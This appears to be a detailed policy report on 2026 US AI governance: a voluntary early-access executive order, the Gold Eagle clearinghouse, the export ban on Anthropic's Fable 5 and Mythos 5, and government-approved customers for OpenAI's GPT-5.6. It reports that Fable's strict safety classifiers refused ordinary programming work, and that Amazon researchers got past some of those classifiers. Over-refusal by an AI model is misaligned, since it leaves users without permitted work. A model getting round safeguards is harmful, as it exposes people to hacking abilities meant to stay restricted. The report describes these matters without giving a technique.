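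Under the framework, a developer can ask whether an unfinished model is covered, give the government early access to it, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners. The government's access is subject to rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property, including protection against misuse by insiders. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or set their number. Before the signing, one source told Axios that a developer that shared a model with Washington first might be unable to share it with allied governments that wanted to run their own safety tests.

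Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers, or who use it during a break-in to commit another crime. It cites three existing laws, on identity fraud, computer hacking and wire fraud. A president can't create a crime by executive order, so the section changes which cases prosecutors pursue first. It has no provisions on the companies that build the models.

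The clause against mandatory licensing stops officials from citing section 3 as the legal basis for a licensing scheme. It applies only to that section, and the order's general provisions preserve agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore still use export controls, as it did against Anthropic the same month. Trump probably gave up little by including the clause, since a president generally needs a statute to make private companies get a license, and he could amend his own order at any time.

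### When the 30 days begin

The order allows the government access to models for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is also a trusted partner, and the first to get the model. The other partners' period comes after the government's 30 days and may last weeks or months, since the order doesn't fix its length. Many descriptions of the order get this timing wrong. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2026), for example, said that the government could vet models "for up to a month before their public release".

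Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 September and wants to use the framework in full.

| Date | What happens | What the order provides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | The developer asks whether the model is covered | Developers may ask but don't have to |
| 8 September | After classified tests, officials answer that it is | The NSA director sets the threshold |
| 10 September | The government gets access | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
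| 10 October | A browser maker, a bank and a power company get access | The developer and officials choose the partners together |
| 21 November | The developer releases the model to everyone | The order sets no date and requires no approval |

By the public release, the government has had the model for 72 days. If the 30 days were counted back from the public release instead, government access would not begin until 22 October, 12 days after the bank started using the model.

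If the government's testers discover on 25 September that the model can break into a widely used system for hospital records, they can tell the developer, propose the maker of that system as a trusted partner, and ask for more time. The developer can turn them down and keep to its dates. The final order left open what to do about a model that failed its vetting, as had the draft, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns*, published the day before the canceled signing.

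The difference in timing would have mattered for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to its partners on 7 April with no plans for a general release. Under the order as written, the government could have had the model from 8 March, but the period described in many news reports would never have begun.

The order gives no date to count back from if a developer releases a model directly to the public without first releasing it to trusted partners. Officials had to work out the details in the unpublished August framework.

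### Discretion and obligation

Critics attacked the order from opposite directions. Some thought it gave officials too much discretion. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft, conceded that a secret benchmark and a say over trusted partners would give officials "a lever to pick winners and losers". The law firm King & Spalding noted that at least part of the evaluation would happen out of public view. According to the accounting firm EY, opponents also worried that companies declining to take part might face risks when security agencies decide what counts as covered.

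The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) denies that the administration is "in the business of picking winners and losers", but nothing in the order backs up that assurance. The order sets no criteria for choosing partners and does not require their names to be published. Under its general provisions, it also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that officials left out could not sue over a breach of the order.

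There is a decent case for keeping the benchmark secret. A public one would show foreign hackers which skills American officials fear most, and a developer could tune a model to score just below the threshold. Neither risk justifies hiding how officials choose the partners.

The opposite complaint was that the order bound no one outside the government. Bannon and the other signatories had asked for mandatory tests. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, also urged the administration to require federal safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). Frazier and Rozenshtein, writing about the draft, thought a "voluntary" approach had become the most this administration would accept, though another administration might have treated it as a starting point. Frazier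 was not neutral, having helped propose a similar trial period for new models, but the signed text supports their view.

This second criticism is correct about what developers must do. How much it matters depends on which developers stay away. The five with CAISI agreements were already letting the government test their models, so for them the order mostly added a classified hacking test and a procedure for choosing partners. It gave the government no power over a developer that refused, and a reckless developer is the most likely to refuse. The day after the signing, Bessent defended the choice to recommend cooperation rather than require it, FedScoop reported.

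The worry about discretion is stronger for everyone other than the developers, who can stay out of the framework if they dislike it. A small company that makes software for hospitals can be affected without having agreed to take part, and the order gives it no way to request early access. If a larger competitor gets a new model six weeks early and the small company doesn't, it will have less time to find flaws in its software before attackers can use the same model.

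Sacks's prediction that voluntary reviews would become compulsory also deserves some weight. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the law firm Skadden wrote that the framework might become a foundation for "more substantial federal oversight" and advised developers to consider leaving room for the 30 days in their release plans. If most large companies did so, a competitor that skipped the review would have to explain why to its customers. This would put real pressure on developers to take part, though it would fall far short of a licensing requirement. Canceling the order would not have kept officials out of release decisions. Frazier and Rozenshtein argued that officials would instead have gotten access through back channels, on terms they made up for each case.

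### Gold Eagle

Linklaters read the deadlines as giving Treasury until 2 July to form the clearinghouse. The administration announced it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) said the clearinghouse had "already begun to intake and prioritize" flaws, but the announcement didn't include the number of reports received or patches issued.

Treasury manages the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, and a senior official told reporters that it would search for flaws with closed models, including Mythos (CyberScoop, *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*). Hegseth, whose department takes part, praised Gold Eagle in the announcement as "the vanguard of America's cyber defense". He had designated the maker of Mythos a supply chain risk four months earlier.

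Reports come in through VINCE, an existing reporting platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs and that CISA uses for its own disclosure program. Software on the platform sorts the reports, merges duplicates and ranks the rest. The most important ones go to analysts at the institute's CERT Coordination Center, who can privately tell the affected product's maker about the vulnerability before the details become public. Gold Eagle can't order anyone to fix a vulnerability, as SC Media noted in *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

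A month later, the security specialists interviewed for Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) doubted that the clearinghouse would do much to coordinate searches for vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security, said that researchers around the world would keep scanning whatever they liked and reporting directly to maintainers. She thought a more realistic goal was to stop federal agencies from duplicating one another's work.

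Opinions differed on whether maintainers still need help checking that reports are real. Dan Lorenc, the head of the software security company Chainguard, thought the problem of false reports was "probably a bit outdated", since users of Mythos and similar models had become better at weeding them out. Daniel Stenberg's experience with curl suggests that some maintainers still need help. Moussouris thought a clearinghouse that confirmed reports and removed duplicates before they reached maintainers would be valuable if officials ran it well.

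The idea with the most support was for the government to advise people about patches. It knows which industries foreign hackers are targeting, so it can help a water utility decide which of forty patches to install first. It can also suggest other protections for industrial machines that nobody can patch. Speed matters because the security company Mandiant had found in March that patches arrived on average seven days after exploits.

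Several critics wanted the money and authority to go elsewhere. Alex Stamos, the security chief of Corridor, said there was "no need for the government to step in", and that if it did, it should rebuild CISA, which Congress had chosen for this work. Lorenc's company runs Athena, one of the rival private schemes, and IBM with Red Hat and the Linux Foundation had started others. These critics have businesses or old working relationships to protect, but Moussouris's objection to Treasury's role seems sound. Researchers and software makers have spent decades learning to trust CERT and CISA, and they have no such history with Treasury.

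She also warned that CERT didn't have enough analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. VINCE stores details of unpatched flaws in many products, so the longer reports wait there, the more a hacker who broke in could steal.

Companies have another reason not to report flaws. A cybersecurity lawyer warned banks that reporting flaws to Gold Eagle could expose them to regulators or lawsuits (Pape, 2026, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*). If a bank reports a flaw in its own systems and a hacker exploits it before the patch is ready, the report is evidence that the bank knew about the flaw. Shane Barney, a former security chief at the federal immigration agency, wanted legal protection for companies that report voluntarily (GovCIO Media & Research, *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*). An executive order can't grant immunity from private lawsuits,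 so that protection would probably have to come from Congress.

In a fact sheet published on 14 August, CISA described Gold Eagle as software for taking in, checking and merging reports "at scale", and said the agency was helping to run it. Neither the fact sheet nor the July announcement shows that the clearinghouse has sped up any patches. Moussouris had asked for a baseline measurement of how long fixes took before Gold Eagle began, so that people could tell whether it had helped.

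## The export ban on Anthropic's models in June 2026

Anthropic released two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the June order. That Friday, the Commerce Department barred the company from giving foreigners access to either model without a license, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer worldwide. According to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, the government had never before used export controls to stop access to a commercial AI model that the public was already using.

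### The release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 went to a small group of organizations that already had Mythos Preview. Anyone could use Fable 5, but it passed risky requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Amazon's cloud division, AWS, began selling Fable 5 the day it was released and told customers that it had "strong safeguards" (AWS, 2026). Two days later Amazon, which was also an investor in Anthropic, raised the alarm about the model.

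The most important safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past them would reach only harmless tasks. But programmers then found Fable refusing ordinary work.

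The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards before the release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. The company had warned at launch that people would find narrower jailbreaks.

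It is unclear whether the government approved the release. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to Anthropic who said it had. A source close to the company told Axios only that Anthropic had informed officials of the release several times and they had not objected. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that officials complained Anthropic had failed to "honor" the June order. But on 9 June the order required little of Anthropic, since early access was voluntary and the agencies were still writing the procedure.

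Officials were already unhappy about who had Mythos. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organizations that were to get the model, many of them overseas. The company later said it had added about 50 more, according to a Washington Post story cited in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). One addition was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Wired identified it as SK Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. SK Telecom said there was no basis for linking it to China. The White House told Axios that it had threatened Anthropic with export controls over the matter, but a source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off the carrier's access without any such threat.

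The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* noted the Post's disclosure that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the paper, and the Post's story makes Amazon's role look smaller. If the story is accurate, Amazon's warning gave some officials a reason for controls they already wanted.

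### Amazon's warning and the calls of 12 June

Amazon's researchers found a way past some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, two sources told Herrera and Nolan. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every laboratory's frontier models, not just Anthropic's.

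A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that Amazon was instead answering the administration's request for feedback (Cai and Haslett, 2026, *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*). Both accounts could be true if officials had asked for feedback before the call. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

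On Friday morning Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross met other officials to discuss the model. They then tried to reach Dario Amodei and heard that he was at a wellness retreat, two officials told Politico. Anthropic called this "absolutely false". A person close to the company said officials first asked for Amodei around noon and were speaking to him by phone within 75 minutes.

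An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. officials gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" that they did not describe. Amodei joined three calls that day with about half a dozen officials, including Bessent, Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He argued that the bypass was narrow and did not remove all of Fable's safeguards. The officials had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and believed they had "proof".

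A senior White House official told Politico that the export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. David Sacks, who was still advising Trump informally, wrote on X that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. The source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything.

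These accounts conflict less than they seem to, since Anthropic could have refused to withdraw Fable but been willing to repair it. A full repair within 90 minutes was unrealistic, as the new classifier did not reach users until more than two weeks later. Anthropic could have paused the model for a weekend as a precaution, and it had good reason to consider this given how often it talks about caution. But officials were asking it to withdraw a product from a very large number of users without telling it what the threat was.

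Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available. Trump had personally authorized the restriction, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Quartz (2026).

### Why the shutdown was worldwide

Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a license to export or transfer the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company didn't comply. The letter didn't forbid Americans to use either model.

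In export law, a foreign person is someone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or an organization not incorporated in the United States. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country is called a "deemed export" because the law treats it as an export to that person's home country. For example, an employer that shows the plans for a controlled machine to an Indian engineer working in Texas on a temporary visa may need the same license as if it had mailed the plans to India.

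Suppose an insurance company in Ohio has 300 programmers who use a coding tool that sends their requests to Fable through one company account. One programmer is a Canadian on a work visa. On the Commerce Department's reading, each answer that programmer receives is an export to Canada. Anthropic can see which company is paying, but not who typed the request or what their citizenship is. Blocking foreign internet addresses wouldn't help, because the programmer is in Ohio. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned businesses that the same problem could arise when their software sent requests to the model automatically.

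Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and that the order took effect immediately. With a month's notice, the company might have kept Fable running for customers that could prove who their users were. The lack of a grace period therefore contributed to the worldwide shutdown almost as much as the rule about foreigners. The letter also barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from the models. Rozenshtein warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that controls on employees might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

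The shutdown alarmed politicians in allied countries. Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it.

### How an is-informed letter works

An is-informed letter is quicker than a public rule. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides that sending a particular item to certain users or places carries an unacceptable risk. It then notifies the company privately, without asking for public comment.

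From then on, the company must stop the exports named in the letter or apply for a license. Anthropic would have had to apply through the bureau's online system, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications, but the bureau doesn't need their agreement to send a letter. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had no interagency review and didn't need one, S&P Global (2026) reported. The license requirement lasts until the bureau revises or withdraws it.

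The bureau had sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explained that the letters usually concerned sales to specific customers, and that broader public restrictions often followed. But the bureau had not previously used such a letter to restrict foreigners everywhere from using a single company's product.

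Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The second is a regulation that requires a license when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

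### Is access to a hosted model an export?

Export law clearly covers some technical information as well as physical goods. A model's weights probably qualify, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Emailing the weights to a foreign laboratory would look much like sending it the plans for a machine. But Fable's weights stay on computers that Anthropic and its cloud partners control, and customers send questions and receive answers over the internet.

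For years, the Commerce Department had treated this kind of remote use as outside its control. Mayer Brown cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau found that using cloud software is not an export if the provider doesn't hand over the technology or source code behind it. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. In January, the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act to let the bureau regulate remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

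The government's best reply is that people can learn a great deal about a model by using it. In distillation, a competitor asks a strong model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic had complained about Chinese laboratories doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because the rules on deemed exports already exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can work backward from it to something like the original instructions. The rules therefore do not treat everything that could reveal a technology as a release of it.

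Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that some of the model's answers are controlled technology. An answer might qualify if it contained the information needed to develop or use a controlled hacking tool. This seems a better argument for restricting dangerous answers than the whole model, since it gives no reason to stop a German accountant from using Fable to check a spreadsheet. To justify the wider ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't separate dangerous requests from harmless ones.

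There are also doubts about the grounds Lutnick chose. The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter applied equally to a British hospital and a Chinese army unit. Mayer Brown called a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented, although it thought the worry about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis. A worldwide rule has some logic, because a foreign agent could easily use a front company in a friendly country.

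The 2018 law may also have required more consultation. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had followed the law's process for identifying an emerging technology, which involves other agencies and public notice. They also asked whether officials had judged every company's models by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

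The government has a reasonably good legal case for controlling the weights but a poor one for controlling ordinary use of a hosted model, because it would have to abandon its own reading of the rules without explaining the change. The June order's clause against mandatory licensing did not prevent the letter.

### Going to court

Anthropic had fewer options than a company fighting an ordinary regulation. It could apply for a license and, if the bureau refused, appeal to the under secretary for industry and security, Kessler, who had joined some of the Friday calls, according to Politico. The 2018 law also exempts export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies usually use to ask judges to cancel an agency's decision as arbitrary. A company therefore can't simply argue that officials weighed the evidence badly, though it can still argue that they went beyond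 what Congress allowed or violated the Constitution.

Anthropic negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June in the federal trial court in Washington. Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and said the shutdown had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The company, which had employees in Canada, argued among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 law.

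Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as its lawyers acknowledged in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). As a result, no judge decided whether access to a hosted model is an export. The ban was hard to challenge because it was brief, and the department could use the same legal theory again.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's answer

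In the letter, Lutnick was concerned that the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. In interviews, officials talked mostly about the jailbreak and Anthropic's attitude. One told FOX Business that the company's "recklessness" had led to the controls (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). FOX Business also reported that the jailbreak gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. These reasons are compatible, because a foreign intelligence service would benefit from a jailbreak, but Lutnick didn't explain the connection in the letter.

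Another possible reason for the ban was a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used Mythos. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor about the suspicion, but it was unclear which group it was, how it gained access or how the White House knew (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

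Anthropic answered on the night of 12 June that the bypass had revealed a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them too. Its fuller account on 30 June said that Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, which the first statement left out. But every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small and cheap models. Several of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also find the flaws.

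Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, agreed that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. The officials who described a much more serious threat gave reporters no technical evidence for it.

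On the available evidence, this bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, but officials could still reasonably worry about the next one. Fable had the same underlying abilities as Mythos, and Amazon had got past part of the safeguards within two days of the release. If someone later found a universal jailbreak, the public could use a model that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release. Anthropic replied that no company can prevent every jailbreak, so developers should make serious ones difficult and monitor for their use. It kept Fable customers' data for 30 days for this purpose.

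Critics suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for the Pentagon dispute. Sacks denied any connection, though Hegseth celebrated the ban as proof that the Pentagon had been right to remove the company. An official told Axios that no other company's model exceeded the bar Mythos had set. That would explain why Anthropic alone got a letter, but not why a result that weaker models could reproduce was enough to trigger the ban. The reports also contain many complaints about Anthropic's manner, and one source said a solution might simply require that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". The ban looks more like the result of anger at a company that officials thought had brushed them off than part of a plan to ruin it, especially as the White House had taken the lead in repairing relations in the spring.

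Anthropic supported government oversight of model releases. Two days before the letter, Amodei had called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other risks (Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*). He wanted the government to be able to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic repeated that officials should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

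Some people thought Anthropic had invited the ban by advertising how dangerous its models were. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) reported that the security researcher Peter Girnus said a company that describes its product as a munition will eventually find a government that believes it. The criticism is partly fair, but supporting a power to block releases doesn't commit Anthropic to accepting every use of it. The letter came without a published standard or an outside assessment that Anthropic could answer. A statute would still need some emergency power in case testers discover a serious jailbreak that needs quick action, but it could require officials to show the developer their evidence and review the decision within days.

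### The talks and the return of Mythos

Talks began the next day, Saturday, when Lutnick and Cairncross spoke with Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, and Sarah Heck, the company's head of public policy. Anthropic also sent three senior technical staff to Washington, including Nicholas Carlini, the first-named author of its report on Mythos Preview. The three met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. While Lutnick was at the G7 summit in France, Chris Fall of CAISI held technical meetings in Washington, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

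Herrera and Nolan reported that by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts considered impossible. But on Thursday 18 June, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal to restore the models and develop a joint method for judging how dangerous a jailbreak is.

Lutnick eased the ban on 26 June, the same day that OpenAI, at the government's request, limited its new model to selected partners. In a second letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to organizations on an attached list and to their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic described the recipients as American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The foreign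 members of Project Glasswing still had to wait for access, and Fable remained unavailable.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew all the controls, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day.

| Who wanted access | After 12 June | After 26 June | After 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American using Fable 5 at home | No license needed, but Anthropic had shut it down | The same | Available from 1 July |
| A person in France using Fable 5 | License needed | License needed | No license needed |
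| A listed American organization's foreign staff using Mythos 5 | License needed | No license needed | No license needed |
| An unlisted Glasswing member abroad using Mythos 5 | License needed | License needed | No license needed, but Anthropic was still coordinating access with officials |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | License needed for both models | License needed only for Fable 5 | No license needed |

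Under the June 26 letter, Anthropic's foreign employees could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but still needed a license for Fable 5, the version designed for the public.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often, so some routine coding and debugging went to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic said that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The only account of CAISI's opinion here is Anthropic's, but if CAISI did think that of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the ban was necessary.

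The company also made four commitments to the government:

- For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it would give officials earlier and wider access to the model and its safeguards before a broad release, with Anthropic staff helping the testers.
- It would quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and misuse, share its new safeguards for testing, and join the vulnerability clearinghouse set up under the June order.
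- It would form teams to work on the government's research priorities and provide computing power for them.
- It would help write a voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

Much of this continued or expanded work that Anthropic was already doing with CAISI. The newest part was a plan, drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, to score jailbreaks on four criteria: how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would have scored very low on the first. A shared scale might have let officials and Anthropic argue about that score on 12 June instead of about whether the company was taking officials seriously. A team was also to watch around the clock for reports of jailbreaks.

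It isn't known whether the commitments were conditions for lifting the ban. In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick mentioned a promise to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" but gave no details. On 30 June he said the bureau had evaluated the risks "now presented" by the models and that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". FOX Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) could not establish which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. There may also have been private terms.

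At the July hearing, Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. He said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, but he did not say when CAISI had evaluated the jailbreak. Amazon's warning reached the White House only a day before the letter, so if officials relied on an evaluation of that finding, it must have been very quick.

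Kessler also told the committee that AI companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the approach in the June order. Participation was still officially voluntary, but a developer that declined had to consider whether it would get the next letter. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), Martijn Rasser argued that the government needed a standard way to evaluate models and remedies proportionate to the problem. In this case, officials could have asked for a tighter classifier within a week or two. The repair Anthropic eventually made would have fit that request almost exactly.

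## Government approval of customers for OpenAI's GPT-5.6

On Friday 26 June 2026, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models to about 20 customers that the government had approved. Officials had asked OpenAI to withhold the models from everyone else, and it agreed, though it had received no export control letter. The same day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of organizations.

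### From briefings to a request

To avoid surprises, OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before the launch, including at meetings Sam Altman held at the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company thought it might have to release the model in stages, but it didn't expect to need government approval for each customer.

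The request came from the White House offices of the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Anthropic had held back Mythos Preview in April on its own initiative, and the export ban came after Fable 5 went on sale. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that they wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate.

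Altman discussed the model with Lutnick on Wednesday 24 June. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* cites sources who said Lutnick warned Altman not to release the model without the agencies' prior approval. Both accounts may describe the same words. Lutnick had sent Anthropic its export control letter 12 days earlier, so even a polite inquiry from him would have been hard to ignore.

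The next day, Altman explained the plan to employees in a memo that The Information obtained. He wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). He added that OpenAI had told officials this was "not our preferred long term model", and that he hoped for a wider release a "couple of weeks later". On Friday he opened his public announcement with "Bad news" and said the limited preview was replacing "the open access launch we were planning on".

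### How the approvals worked

OpenAI executives told Wired that the company had sent the government a list of proposed customers and received feedback on it (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*). They said they couldn't share how the White House was deciding. OpenAI expected to add customers the following week, including some international partners. Amazon's service for running AI models, Bedrock, was one way to access the models, Quartz (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg.

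OpenAI's public statement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), described the customers as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that OpenAI had only told officials who they were. Altman's memo is better evidence of what happened, because he was explaining the arrangement to people who had to carry it out, and "customer by customer" is difficult to misread. It isn't publicly known whether officials rejected any of the customers.

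The restriction covered all three versions of GPT-5.6: Sol, the strongest; Terra, a cheaper model for everyday work; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. The security concern was mainly about Sol. On one test of exploiting software flaws, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. In tests on Firefox and Chromium, the open-source browser underlying Chrome, Sol found bugs and some components of an exploit but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below "critical", the level that requires the strictest precautions under the company's safety policy. OpenAI acknowledged that such thresholds can't account for every way someone might use a model or combine it with other tools.

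OpenAI complied with the arrangement but objected to it. The company did not want this kind of government access process to become "the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. It accepted a short delay as the quickest way to a general release, and said it was working with the administration on a "repeatable process" for later models.

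CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, ran further tests during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, OpenAI announced that all three models would be available to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official objected to the term, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". This is legally correct, but it doesn't describe the previous two weeks very well, since OpenAI had wanted an open launch and changed its plans because the government asked. A week before this denial, Lutnick had also said that he had worked with Anthropic to "approve" Fable 5.

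### The request and the June order

OpenAI presented the preview as a stopgap until officials finished the voluntary framework that Trump had ordered on 2 June. The framework wasn't due until 1 August, so officials were using parts of it before they had agreed on the rules.

| Matter | The June order | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Officials involved | Treasury, the NSA and CISA design the framework and consult others | Two White House offices made the request; the Commerce secretary spoke to Altman |
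| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold for hacking ability | All three versions, before the threshold was due |
| Government's early look | Access for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | About a month of previews before the first customers got access |
| Choice of customers | The developer and the government select trusted partners together | OpenAI proposed names and the government approved them |
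| General release | No date and no approval required | 13 days after the preview began, following more tests |

The timing was close to what Trump had ordered, although "previewing" may have meant demonstrations rather than full access to the model. The important difference was the purpose of the customer list. Under the text of the order on the White House website, developers "would be able to" choose trusted partners with the government, so that important organizations get a head start. The order doesn't let officials decide when everyone else gets the model. With GPT-5.6, the list also determined who could have the model at all while the government finished its tests.

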